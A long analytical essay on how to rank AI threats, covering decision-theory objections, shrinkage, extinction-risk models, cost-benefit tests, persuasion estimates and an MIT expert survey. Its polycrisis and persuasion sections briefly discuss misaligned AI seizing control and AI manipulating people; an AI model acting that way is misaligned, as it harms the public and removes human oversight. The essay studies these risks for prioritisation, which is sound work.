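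How an analyst groups the risks is a more practical problem for AI threats. Barrington (2022) points out in *Deontological decision theory* that what a probability cut-off excludes depends on how someone describes the world. With a cut-off of 1 in 100,000, a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of an engineered pandemic counts. But if the analyst lists 200 equally likely pathogens separately, each has a chance of about 1 in 200,000, and the whole risk is excluded. It is also excluded if the analyst calculates the risk per day, which is about 1 in 365,000.

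Barrington also notes that people who use a cut-off are indifferent between a small risk and a much smaller one if both are below it. They would have no reason to take even a free precaution that reduced such a risk.

More careful versions of a probability cut-off ignore only the extreme best and worst outcomes, up to a fixed total probability. Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise procedure of this kind either leads back to fanatical choices or produces circular preferences. Letting the cut-off vary with the situation doesn't help. These objections rule out a cut-off as a general theory of rational choice, but an analyst can still use one as a rough filter after adding up the probabilities of all the ways an outcome could happen over a year.

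### Pulling weak estimates toward a prior

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, took another approach in *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011). A restaurant with three reviews averaging 5 stars is probably worse than one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. The review site BeerAdvocate adjusts for small numbers of reviews by adding ten imaginary average reviews, each worth 3.66 stars, to every beer's score. With the same adjustment, the first restaurant would get 3.97 stars and the second 4.70.

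This is called shrinkage. The analyst starts with a prior, which is what they would expect before seeing the estimate, and moves the estimate towards it. The weaker the evidence, the further it moves. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, worked out the implications for Karnofsky. If the prior and the error in the estimate both follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, the formula is:

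**adjusted estimate = (prior mean ÷ prior variance + estimate ÷ error variance) ÷ (1 ÷ prior variance + 1 ÷ error variance)**

The variance is the square of the standard deviation. In Karnofsky's example, the prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the estimate is 10.

| Standard deviation of the error | Adjusted estimate |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8 |
| 1 | 5 |
| 3 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.1 |

Karnofsky then applies the formula to a mugger who promises a benefit of X, and assumes the estimate's error also has a standard deviation of X. The adjusted value is X ÷ (X² + 1). A promise of 10 is worth about 0.1 and a promise of 1,000 about 0.001, so bigger promises make the offer less attractive.

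That result depends on the error growing with the promise. If the standard deviation of the error stayed at 10, a promise of 1,000 would be worth 9.9, or 100 times as much as a promise of 10. Shrinkage therefore counts against claims with little evidence, and a large threat with good evidence can still rank first.

The bell curve matters too, since it makes extreme values almost impossible from the start. Harm from AI threats probably varies much more than that, so it makes sense to apply the formula to logarithms, as Karnofsky suggests for such cases. Suppose an analyst expects a typical AI threat to cost 10,000 life-years a year, give or take a factor of ten. Researchers estimate that a well-studied threat costs 100,000, give or take a factor of two, and that a speculative one costs 10 million, give or take a factor of 1,000. (Each factor is one standard deviation.)

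After shrinkage, the median is 83,000 life-years for the well-studied threat and 20,000 for the speculative one, which reverses their order. But the speculative threat still ranks first by expected harm, because its average is 217,000 compared with about 103,000. Its lead has fallen from a hundredfold to about twofold. If the analyst's prior had a spread of five instead of ten, the well-studied threat would rank first, with an average of 85,000 compared with 49,000.

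So the choice of prior can decide the ranking, and any particular prior is hard to justify. Karnofsky reports that BeerAdvocate's rankings changed dramatically when the site changed its prior, even though it had the average score of all beers to work from. Nobody knows the average harm of all AI threats, or which threats belong in the average. Karnofsky concludes that the adjustment usually has to rely on judgement. Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019) also criticises shrinkage as a practical solution.

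There is still good reason to adjust in that direction. Muehlhauser explains in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* that the option with the highest estimate usually turns out worse than predicted, even if the estimates are unbiased. If ten threats are equally harmful and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error, the top one looks on average 1.5 standard deviations worse than it is. The threat at the top of a ranking is probably there partly because someone overestimated it.

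### Why a high risk can make prevention less valuable

So far, the calculations have assumed that if humanity avoids extinction now, it gets the whole billion years. Thorstad drops this assumption. In the simplest version of the model, every century is worth *v* and has the same risk of extinction, *r*. The expected value of the future is:

**v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r) ÷ r**

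If the risk of extinction is 20% in every century, humanity's expected future is only four centuries. With 10 billion people in each, that is 40 billion expected lives instead of 10¹⁷.

Now suppose a policy cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f*, from *r* to (1 − *f*)*r*. The chance of surviving the century rises by *fr*. Survival is worth *v* for this century plus v(1 − r) ÷ r for the ones after it, which adds up to v ÷ r. The policy is therefore worth:

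**fr × (v ÷ r) = fv**

In Thorstad's model, the value of halving the risk doesn't depend on how high the risk is. Halving a 20% risk adds 10 percentage points to the chance of reaching a future worth 5*v*, and halving a 2% risk adds 1 point to the chance of reaching one worth 50*v*. Both are worth 0.5*v*, the value of half a century. Cutting the risk by a fixed number of percentage points is worth less when the risk is high. A cut of 0.1 points is worth 0.5*v* if the risk is 0.2%, but only 0.005*v* if it is 20%. People who think extinction is likely often cite its likelihood as a reason to believe that preventing it has astronomical value, but in this model a high risk is a reason to doubt that.

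The result still leaves extinction near the top of most rankings. A century with 10 billion people alive at any time contains a trillion life-years. Cutting this century's extinction risk by 1 part in 200,000 would be worth 5 million life-years, as much as eliminating the hypothetical chatbot harm for the whole century.

Thorstad also tests more optimistic assumptions. If the value of a century grows with the square of the time from now, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 4.5*v* at a 20% risk and 49,950*v* at a 0.2% risk, so pessimism about the risk lowers the value of cutting it even more. Without growth, cutting the risk by a tenth in every future century is worth only five ninths of *v* at a 20% risk.

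The result does reverse if we assume that the risk is high now but will soon fall to a very low level and stay there. Thorstad calls this assumption the time of perils hypothesis. The table gives the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth, if the risk is 20% per century until the dangerous period ends.

| Risk per century afterwards | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
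|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6*v* | 0.4*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 0.1% | 16*v* | 2.8*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 0.01% | 160*v* | 26.9*v* | 0.1*v* |

Thorstad compares this to someone with a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts only a weekend, it makes sense to spend a lot on surviving it. If it lasts all year, that person will almost certainly die anyway and might do better to enjoy the time left.

Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall so far. If new technology made the risk high, further advances could raise it. Growing wisdom and international cooperation would help, but Thorstad argues that they are unlikely to make humanity thousands of times safer. Thorstad considers one of the best arguments for such a fall to be that richer societies will spend more on safety, but objects that it treats consumption as the source of the danger, whereas the worst risks come from technology.

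The paper gives only a footnote to the argument that advanced AI might end the dangerous period, or "time of perils", for example by putting civilisation under the control of a single entity that can manage the other risks. In a comment on Harris's summary of the paper, one reader called this the main reason most people believe in the time of perils and considered its omission a serious flaw. Another replied that the idea that AI will fix everything forever is popular in a few subcultures but unproven. If AI could end the time of perils, losing control of it would be much worse than the constant-risk model implies, because humanity would also lose its best chance of lasting safety.

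A commenter on *Extinction risk and longtermism* makes the broader criticism that Thorstad doesn't adequately consider uncertainty about which model is right. That uncertainty can completely change the answer. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the risk will fall to 0.01% after two centuries and a 90% chance that it will stay at 20%. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth about 16*v* on average, and nearly all of that comes from the less likely model.

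But this repeats the mugger's move, because an advocate can always propose another model in which the later risk is even lower, and give it a small probability. According to a summary of Thorstad's *Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk*, even a 1 in 100 million improvement in humanity's chance of lasting until the earth becomes less habitable requires the later risk to be about 1 in a million per century or lower. Anyone who counts 10¹⁷ future lives needs a reason to expect a risk that low.

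### Is AI catastrophe a tiny probability?

Slate Star Codex objects to discussing AI risk as a form of Pascal's mugging, because the movement to reduce AI risk doesn't depend on that argument and rarely uses it. The forecasts discussed earlier support this, since even the superforecasters' 0.38% chance of extinction from AI by 2100 is about 40 trillion times the 1 in 10 quadrillion chance in Pascal's mugging. People insure their homes against risks of around 0.38%. The estimates may be wrong, which is a reason to lower them but not to treat them as zero.

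Shulman and Thornley go further and argue that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes even if future generations don't matter. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They combine estimates of 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for nuclear war into a total risk of at least 17% over a century, or about 1.85% per decade. That gives the average American about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next decade, ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

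They then apply the test that American agencies use for road safety:

1. A set of measures against all three dangers would cost less than $400 billion over ten years and would reduce the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points.
2. A catastrophe would kill at least five ninths of the population, so the measures would save an expected 181,500 American lives.
3. At $7 million per life, the low end of the Department of Transportation's range, these lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
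4. Because the benefit arrives later, they discount it by 7% a year for ten years, which leaves $646 billion.

About $517 billion of this goes to Americans who are already alive, still more than the cost. Shulman and Thornley consider a reduction of 0.5 points more realistic, which would raise the benefits fivefold.

Their plan sets aside at most $10 billion for AI safety and governance. At the same exchange rate, that spending pays for itself if it lowers the risk of a global catastrophe over the decade by about 1 in 65,000. That reduction is small, but betting on it is much less extreme than any of the philosophers' examples.

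The weakest estimate is that the measures would cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley defend it by asking readers to imagine many worlds like ours and consider whether the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least 1 in 1,000 of them. They find this plausible but have no trial or historical record to support it. The 17% risk estimate is also uncertain. If the true risk were a tenth of that and the measures reduced it by the same proportion, the benefit would fall to $65 billion, far below the cost.

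The pandemic measures can be justified without such guesses. COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, so lowering the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would be worth up to $32 billion a year. The measures cost less than that. Pandemics of that size have happened about once a century, but there is no comparable record for loss of control.

A threat also doesn't rank first just because spending to reduce it passes a cost-benefit test. If a $400 billion package lowers the risk of a catastrophe that would kill 5 billion people worldwide by 0.1 percentage points, it prevents an expected 5 million deaths at $80,000 each. Wilkinson cites a GiveWell estimate that one charity could prevent a young child's death from malaria for about $3,700. Even if the package lowered the risk by 0.5 points, it would cost $16,000 per death prevented. The package may be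 an excellent use of an American safety budget, but someone who wants to save as many present lives as possible could do better elsewhere. To rank the threat above malaria, they would need to count future generations or expect a much larger reduction in risk.

Shulman and Thornley think governments shouldn't give future generations overwhelming weight, because doing so could justify cutting pensions and medical care to pay for underground colonies, and voters would reject any government that tried. They would let governments pay for extra protection, such as refuges, to the extent that living people want to protect their descendants. That is a good rule for a democracy, but it doesn't answer the ethical question of how much future lives are worth.

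The answer matters most when comparing catastrophes. Suppose an epidemic has a 1% chance of killing 5 billion people, after which the survivors recover, and a loss of control over AI has a 0.1% chance of killing all 8 billion. Counting only people alive today, the epidemic is about six times as bad, with 50 million expected deaths compared with 8 million. If we also count the 40 billion future lives that extinction prevents in Thorstad's constant-risk model, the expected loss from AI rises to 48 million lives and the two are nearly equal. If extinction risk instead falls to 0.1% per century after two dangerous centuries, the loss of control is more than 100 times as bad as the epidemic.

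## How much risk would fall if one threat were reduced

An official with an extra $1 million needs to know the money's marginal value, which is how much expected harm falls for one more unit of effort or spending. A ranking by expected harm doesn't show this, because work on the worst threat may already have a large budget, or nobody may know how to reduce that threat.

### Scale, tractability and neglectedness

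A common way to estimate marginal value comes from 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, which the careers charity uses to advise people on what to work on. It multiplies three fractions:

**harm prevented per extra dollar = (harm prevented ÷ share of the problem solved) × (share of the problem solved ÷ % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources ÷ extra dollars)**

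The fractions measure scale, tractability (which 80,000 Hours calls solvability) and neglectedness. The middle terms cancel, so the formula is true by definition, and any error in its result for a threat comes from the numbers put into it.

Tractability is usually the hardest factor to estimate. 80,000 Hours defines it as the share of a problem that would disappear if the resources devoted to it doubled. *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems* suggests 10% to 100% for a problem where progress is easy and perhaps 1% where it is slow.

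In the earlier comparison, which used GovAI's average death toll, the expected harm was 1.2 million life-years per year from an AI-assisted epidemic and 50,000 from chatbots. The budgets in this table and the effects of doubling them are invented.

| | Epidemic | Chatbot harm |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm per year | 1,200,000 life-years | 50,000 life-years |
| Share removed by doubling the budget | 5% | 10% |
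| Current yearly budget | $2 billion | $20 million |
| Budget increase from an extra $1 million | 0.05% | 5% |
| Harm prevented by the extra $1 million | 30 life-years | 250 life-years |

The epidemic is 24 times as harmful, but the extra money does about eight times as much good if spent on chatbot safety, mostly because the chatbot budget is so small.

This does not mean the whole epidemic budget should move to chatbot safety. If halving that budget added as much harm as doubling it removes, the cut would lead to the loss of another 60,000 life-years a year, which is more than the total loss from chatbots. The advantage of chatbot safety also shrinks as its budget grows. If every further doubling saves another 5,000 life-years a year, an extra dollar does equal good in either cause once the chatbot budget reaches about $170 million. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) warns that the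 framework is meant for choices at the margin and is a poor guide for a whole research community or a large funder. If everyone left the crowded problems, those would soon be neglected.

People also tend to give neglectedness too much weight, as *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* and *Against neglectedness* both argue. Neglectedness is often the easiest of the three to estimate, while tractability is mostly a guess. But a small budget is a weak reason to spend more if nobody knows how to spend the money well. If doubling the chatbot budget removed only 1% of the harm, the extra $1 million would save 25 life-years, and the epidemic would again rank higher.

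### Harms that weaken the response to other harms

The table is based on the assumption that reducing one of the two threats leaves the other unchanged, which is doubtful for many AI threats. For example, people who have stopped trusting official information are harder to vaccinate, so the same virus would kill more people.

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) describes how links like this could create an existential risk. In the usual "decisive" account, an extremely capable AI causes one abrupt disaster. In Kasirzadeh's "accumulative" account, many smaller disruptions weaken society's ability to recover, until another shock causes a permanent collapse.

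In the paper's example, set in 2040, deepfakes and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate almost impossible, criminals can break into household devices, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts the power on three continents. Markets crash and people riot. Years of disinformation make it harder to restore order, governments are too busy at home to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. Manipulation doesn't kill anyone directly in this scenario, but it makes every other problem harder to deal with.

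*A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) gives more concrete examples of how AI could contribute to a polycrisis, a set of harms that do much more damage together than they would separately. Unemployment and inequality could cause unrest. Repeated attacks could use up public money and staff, much as COVID-19 left British hospitals with little spare capacity at its peaks. Rich people could buy their way out of many of the problems and so have less reason to fix them. Disinformation could stop people from agreeing on what the problems are.

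Bales thinks a society in this state could end up under the lasting control of a few people, or hand over so many decisions to AI systems that no one controls its direction. A misaligned AI could also take over more easily. An AI that already runs much of the economy needs less ability to seize the rest, and a divided public is slower to notice and resist. If that is right, stronger institutions would lower the risk of a takeover even if no AI system became safer.

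The argument's weak point is the evidence for the links. Kasirzadeh answers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity by arguing that the modern world is far more interconnected, and cites how quickly COVID-19 spread from one region to all the others. But civilisation survived COVID-19, so the example is much better evidence that harm can spread than that it can cause collapse. Kasirzadeh also argues that the theory's complexity is an advantage, because the theory implies that governments should monitor for critical thresholds. But governments would first have to know where those thresholds are, and Kasirzadeh concedes in a footnote that researchers still need to build models of the feedback loops and check them against historical data.

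Bales claims only that a catastrophic polycrisis is plausible enough to deserve study, and deliberately concentrates on what could go wrong. Interactions between threats can also reduce risk, since a dramatic AI accident might lead to rules that reduce several other harms. An earlier paper, *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022), also doesn't address the net effect of such interactions. Bales acknowledges that disinformation campaigns have plausibly had little effect on election results so far, which fits the small effects that researchers have measured. So even the first step from persuasion to wider harm is weak at present. These papers give good reason to look for connections between threats, but they don't provide a probability to use in a ranking.

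### Barnes's estimate for persuasion

In *Risks from AI persuasion*, written in late 2021, about a year before ChatGPT, Barnes tried to estimate roughly the size of one of these connections. Ideologies that spread aggressively already tend to grow, but two things limit them: people drift away from their parents' beliefs, and facts make false ideas somewhat harder to sustain. Very persuasive AI could weaken both limits. People would then have more reason to avoid anything from the other side, for fear that a rival AI was manipulating them. Barnes thinks the result could be stable authoritarian states, or isolated groups that cooperate poorly and mishandle dangerous technology.

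Barnes is concerned mainly because human time limits personal persuasion today. A chatbot that someone talks to every day might influence them as much as an opinionated spouse does. Training it would also be affordable, since $100 million would pay for 30 million ten-minute practice conversations at $20 an hour.

The essay also gives serious reasons for doubt. Evolution should have made people hard to manipulate, and only about 5% of Americans switched between leaning Republican and leaning Democratic from 2011 to 2017. Barnes gave a 15% chance that highly persuasive AI would be feasible at least a year before AI that can plan strategically over long periods, and a 30% chance for a companion chatbot with roughly as much influence as a spouse. She called these "very made-up numbers". One commenter thought her concern was too exotic, since cheaper censorship and more effective propaganda would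 be dangerous enough without charming chatbots.

Barnes guessed that the threat from persuasion is "maybe 10x smaller" than the threat from ordinary alignment failure. But she added that a quarter of the alignment-failure scenarios might also involve large-scale persuasion.

A threat can add risk on its own and also play a part in another threat, which makes it easy to count the same risk twice. Suppose alignment failure has a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and 2.5 percentage points of that involve persuasion. Persuasion on its own adds 1 point, for a total of 11%. An analyst who lists "alignment failure" at 10% and "anything involving persuasion" at 3.5% gets a total of 13.5%, which is 2.5 points too high.

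### Two causes that add up to more than the total

Better labels would fix that error. There is another kind of double counting that they can't fix, because it comes from the way causes combine. Suppose that AI is hard to control and the public is easy to manipulate, and that the risk of catastrophe depends on both:

| Problems that remain | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Both | 5% |
| Only AI that is hard to control | 1% |
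| Only a public that is easy to manipulate | 1% |
| Neither | 0% |

Solving either the control problem or manipulation alone lowers the risk from 5% to 1%, a fall of 4 percentage points. The two reductions add up to 8 points, more than the total risk, because 3 of the 5 points require both problems and so count towards each.

An analyst could split the shared part equally and give each problem 2.5 points. The contributions would then add up to 5 and fit in a pie chart, but the chart would understate what solving one problem achieves. For choosing the next project, the right figure for each problem is 4 points. The two figures can't be added together, because once one problem is solved, solving the other removes only 1 more point.

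Contributions can also add up to less than the total. If either problem alone were enough to produce the full 5% risk, solving just one would leave the risk at 5%. Each problem's contribution would then be zero, and a funder who looked at them separately would support work on neither.

### Is persuasion a hundredth of the problem?

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah used this kind of measure in a GPT-3-era forum exchange with Wei Dai, a longtime writer on AI risk. They were discussing problems that might remain even with "intent alignment", meaning AI systems that try to do what their users want. In one of Dai's examples, your AI receives a moral argument from a friend of yours and can't tell whether a hostile AI is using the friend to manipulate you.

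Shah thought extra work on such problems was less valuable than extra work on intent alignment. He preferred to compare the value of extra work because it isn't always clear what counts as a loss. People have different goals, so the future will disappoint almost everyone to some extent, and this disappointment is only worth calling a loss if someone could do something about it.

Dai asked for ballpark figures. Shah offered some "very fake numbers" for persuasion:

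- Alignment is 100 times as likely to cause an existential catastrophe if people who focus on the long-term future do nothing about either problem.
- A piece of alignment work is 10 times as likely to be aimed at the right problem, because so little was known about what future AI would be able to do and when.
- A piece of alignment work is 10 times as hard to produce.

That makes alignment work 100 × 10 ÷ 10, or 100, times as valuable as work on persuasion. Dai found the ratio of 100 between the two risks "really extreme" and estimated it at 1 to 5. If alignment failure has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, persuasion would have a 0.1% chance by Shah's ratio and a 2% to 10% chance by Dai's.

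Shah confirmed the 0.1%, which he defined as the chance that an existential catastrophe happens that would not have happened if persuasion had been solved and everything else had stayed the same. He gave several reasons for the low number. People would have to choose to build very persuasive AI, the defences would have to fail, and the damage would have to be bad enough to destroy humanity's prospects. He also expected that a similar amount of discussion would let him come up with 10 to 300 other risks about as plausible as persuasion. And if persuasion did become a huge problem, he thought society was probably terrible at cooperating, in which case something else would have caused a catastrophe anyway.

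Dai relied less on numbers, arguing that unless AI can tell an honest argument from one designed to manipulate, people will either fall for the manipulation or have to stop discussing important questions with each other. Shah suggested that the AI could point out that an argument was one-sided and had good counterarguments. Dai replied that people fall for bad counterarguments too. Many people might also ask their AI to lock in their current beliefs, because their group would reward them for it.

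Shah's argument from the number of other risks wrongly treats the probabilities as mutually exclusive, so that if there are ten comparable risks, none can be above one in ten. The example with two causes shows that they can overlap, since a catastrophe that needs both problems counts in full for each, so ten risks could all contribute more than one in ten. His point about a society that fails at everything is sound and lowers the number for persuasion, but it can't establish whether the ratio should be 100 or 5.

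The answer also depends on when the estimate is made. Researchers can now study persuasive chatbots directly, so the handicap for aiming at the wrong problem has probably shrunk. If it has disappeared, Shah's other numbers make alignment work 10 times as valuable as work on persuasion, down from 100. If alignment is instead only 1 to 5 times as large a risk, as Dai's ratio has it, work on persuasion would be 2 to 10 times as valuable as alignment work. Shah said in advance that a result in favour of persuasion would probably have made him distrust the numbers rather than change his mind, so the 100 is best read as a description of his existing view. It also covers only existential catastrophes, not any ordinary harm from slanted chatbots.

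### Does fear of catastrophe crowd out present harms?

Some critics think talk about catastrophe makes other AI harms worse by drawing attention away from them. *Big Bang, Low Bar* quotes a 2023 *Nature* editorial that urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) demands immediate action on bias, lost jobs and concentrated computing power, and dismisses discussion of existential risk as "speculative ideology". *Big Bang, Low Bar* asks why people shouldn't care about both kinds of risk and the connections between them.

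*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested the claim in three survey experiments with 10,800 people. Two took place in the United States, and one was split between the United States and the UK. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ only in content. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely these outcomes were within ten years and how big the impact would be.

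The headlines about extinction raised the rating of AI's ability to cause an existential disaster by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The rating of its ability to cause immediate harm rose slightly. In every group of the third experiment, people thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

One result did suggest distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses across the three experiments, and this result just missed statistical significance after correction for the number of tests. In the third experiment, the rating was 0.11 points higher, a difference that could easily be chance. Judging by its p-value, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.2 to +0.4, so a fall of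 0.42 looks unlikely.

The blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* concludes from this study that the distraction claim "simply is not true", which is too strong. Reading a few headlines in a survey is very different from years of news coverage. People can also rate every danger highly, whereas a foundation has limited money for grants and a parliament has limited time for bills. Hoes was more careful in a statement from the University of Zurich, saying that the discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of present ones. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and the attention of regulators.

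Funding and policy on other AI threats in 2023, when extinction was suddenly in the news, are mildly reassuring. That August, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years, almost four times as much per year as its 2021 grant of $570,000 over five years. President Biden's October executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job losses. But nobody knows how large the grant or how strong the order would have been without the talk of extinction, and foundations often decide on grants many months ahead.

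The UK's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 fits the critics' account better. Three of its four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk, and one dealt with democracy, civil rights and fairness. The organisers said that existing international processes and national governments were better placed to handle bias and misinformation. That is a reasonable division of labour if those bodies have the staff and money for it.

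## How experts rank AI risks

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) ranks 24 AI risks, from toxic content to weapons, based on the judgement of 272 experts from 37 countries. To qualify, experts needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI risk. Researchers from MIT and the University of Queensland in Australia published it in June 2026.

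The survey used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions several times and see each other's anonymous answers in between. It ran for three rounds from September to November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three. For each risk in their own field, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, according to how likely they thought each level was by 2030. They did this once for a "business as usual" scenario, in which governments and organisations take no additional measures against AI risks, and once for a "pragmatic mitigations" scenario, in which they take practical and cost-effective ones.

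The severity scale covers ten kinds of harm, including damage to the environment and loss of privacy. The table shows three of them.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | Minor violations at most |
| 2. Minor | Worse injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference, widespread misinformation |
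| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| 5. Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Global collapse of democracy |

MIT FutureTech, the MIT group behind the study, told the experts that if a risk could cause several kinds of harm, they should use the highest level any of those harms would reach.

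### The five risks at the top

These five risks had the highest average severity under business as usual. The brackets show 95% confidence intervals.

| Risk | Average severity | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 | With mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
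| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 5–10% |

"Dangerous capabilities" covers harm from AI abilities such as deception, hacking or weapons design, whether the cause is misuse, an accident or a misaligned system. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers only deliberate attacks that use AI. "Competitive dynamics" refers to companies or countries racing ahead and releasing unsafe systems.

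In MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood*, each level of harm has a number from 1 to 5, and the average weights each number by its probability. For example, a risk with a 50% chance of causing substantial harm (3) and a 50% chance of causing severe harm (4) would score 3.5.

By this measure, dangerous capabilities and false information are almost tied, although experts thought a catastrophe was 1.7 times as likely from dangerous capabilities. False information makes up the difference below the catastrophic level, where its average severity is about 3.2, compared with 3.1 for dangerous capabilities.

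The average is a poor guide to expected harm because it treats every step between levels as equal, while in dollars each level is roughly 100 times as bad as the one below it. Suppose the five levels stand for losses of $10,000, $1 million, $100 million, $10 billion and $1 trillion. Catastrophes then contribute $215 billion to the expected loss from dangerous capabilities and $128 billion to the expected loss from false information. The other four levels together can add at most $9 billion to either. A ranking by expected harm would therefore be almost the same as a ranking by the chance of catastrophe.

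Even this probably understates the difference, because it assumes that all catastrophes are equally large. The top level has no upper limit, so it includes both an epidemic that kills just over a million people and the extinction of humanity.

Sorting by the chance of catastrophe would also change which risks are in the top five. Mitigations lowered the chance of a catastrophe from AI that pursues its own goals by 8 percentage points to 9%, so it must have been about 17% under business as usual. That is well above the chance for false information, but AI that pursues its own goals is not in the table because its average severity is lower. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) wrongly presented the five risks with the highest average severity as the five most likely to be catastrophic.

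With mitigations, each risk's average severity fell by 0.36 to 0.53 points, and the ranking changed. The figure for competitive dynamics fell by more than half, and environmental harm, at 12%, was level with weapons and dangerous capabilities.

A larger drop does not necessarily mean that a risk is more tractable. Saeri and colleagues point out that a risk with a high probability has more room to fall, and that experts may have imagined different mitigations. The experts' written comments show that they did. One counted slowing down AI progress among the pragmatic mitigations against misaligned AI. Another, who rated the loss of human autonomy, was thinking of takedowns and labels that show where content comes from.

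### A million deaths or $100 billion

Axios also reported a one-in-five chance of dangerous weapons capabilities or mass harm "that could kill millions in the next five years". The study doesn't support this, because it also counts a financial loss of $100 billion as a catastrophe. At the $8.75 million per life that GovAI uses, a million deaths would equal a loss of $8.75 trillion, almost 90 times that threshold. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds for different kinds of harm may not be equivalent, and that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to 1 million.

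The comments suggest that some of the 21% for weapons and cyberattacks doesn't refer to deaths, but nobody knows how much. One expert wrote that cyberattacks involving AI already cost far more than $20 billion a year, or $100 billion over five years. Another wrote the same about AI scams. A third pointed out that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 each were out of work for a year, the loss would count as catastrophic even if society was flourishing. On this scale, many separate small losses can add up to a catastrophe.

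An expert who thinks a risk has already passed the threshold should put the chance of catastrophe near 100%. If one expert in ten does that and the other nine answer 0%, the average is 10%. So a result above 10% could come from a small minority who read the scale differently. Saeri and colleagues report that experts disagreed most about the catastrophic end. They published their data, so anyone can check the medians.

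The scale also has a gap. Early testers thought $10 billion was too low a threshold for a catastrophe, since some risks already cause more damage than that every year. The researchers raised the threshold to $100 billion but left the severe level ending at $10 billion, so a $50 billion loss doesn't fit any level.

It is also inconsistent about political manipulation. It lists election interference and widespread misinformation as only minor harms under democratic norms, but gives nationwide disinformation as an example of a severe harm under harmful content. An expert who noticed both entries would rate such a campaign as severe, following the rule about using the highest level.

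### How much of the harm comes from AI?

Slattery (2026), in *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI* announced the study on the Effective Altruism Forum, where a reader, Vasco Grilo, asked how much the probabilities would change if they covered all sources of risk instead of just AI. If they hardly changed, he suggested, AI might not have increased the risks, and people might associate the risks with AI because it is becoming part of almost everything.

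MIT FutureTech asked how likely each level of harm was "to occur from" a risk but gave no comparison with a world without AI, which is a serious problem for the ranking. One of the experts raised the issue during the study. Commenting on AI that works less well for some groups than others, the expert asked whether harm meant the total or the difference from a world without AI. The expert gave the example of a formula for estimating kidney function that overrates the health of some patients, who then miss out on transplants. The harm from the formula depends on whether those patients would otherwise have had a better test or none.

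Whether experts count a whole risk or only the part AI adds matters most for risks that are already large without AI. One expert who chose environmental harm as a top concern said it was severe even before AI and that AI adds a significant portion. If some experts counted only that portion and others counted the whole problem, their average has no clear meaning. By contrast, experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's epidemic survey estimated the risk both with and without certain AI abilities, so an analyst can subtract one number from the other to find how much risk those abilities add.

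Grilo's suggestion that AI may not have increased the risks is much less convincing for AI that pursues its own goals, a risk that can't exist without AI. But it could easily change the order of the other risks, because cybercrime and inequality would both lose part of their totals, and nothing in the study shows how much.

### Different experts for different risks

Experts rated severity only in fields they knew, so a different group rated each risk. A group of 120 experts rated dangerous capabilities, while 71 rated false information and 34 rated environmental harm. Saeri and colleagues warn that experts may be especially worried about the risk they specialise in. If climate specialists worry more than computer security specialists, environmental harm will rank too high.

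Chance matters less for the largest differences. The 8.7-point gap between dangerous capabilities and false information has a 95% range of roughly 2 to 15 points, if we treat the two groups as independent. But the gap between dangerous capabilities and weapons is half a point, which is far too small to rank one above the other.

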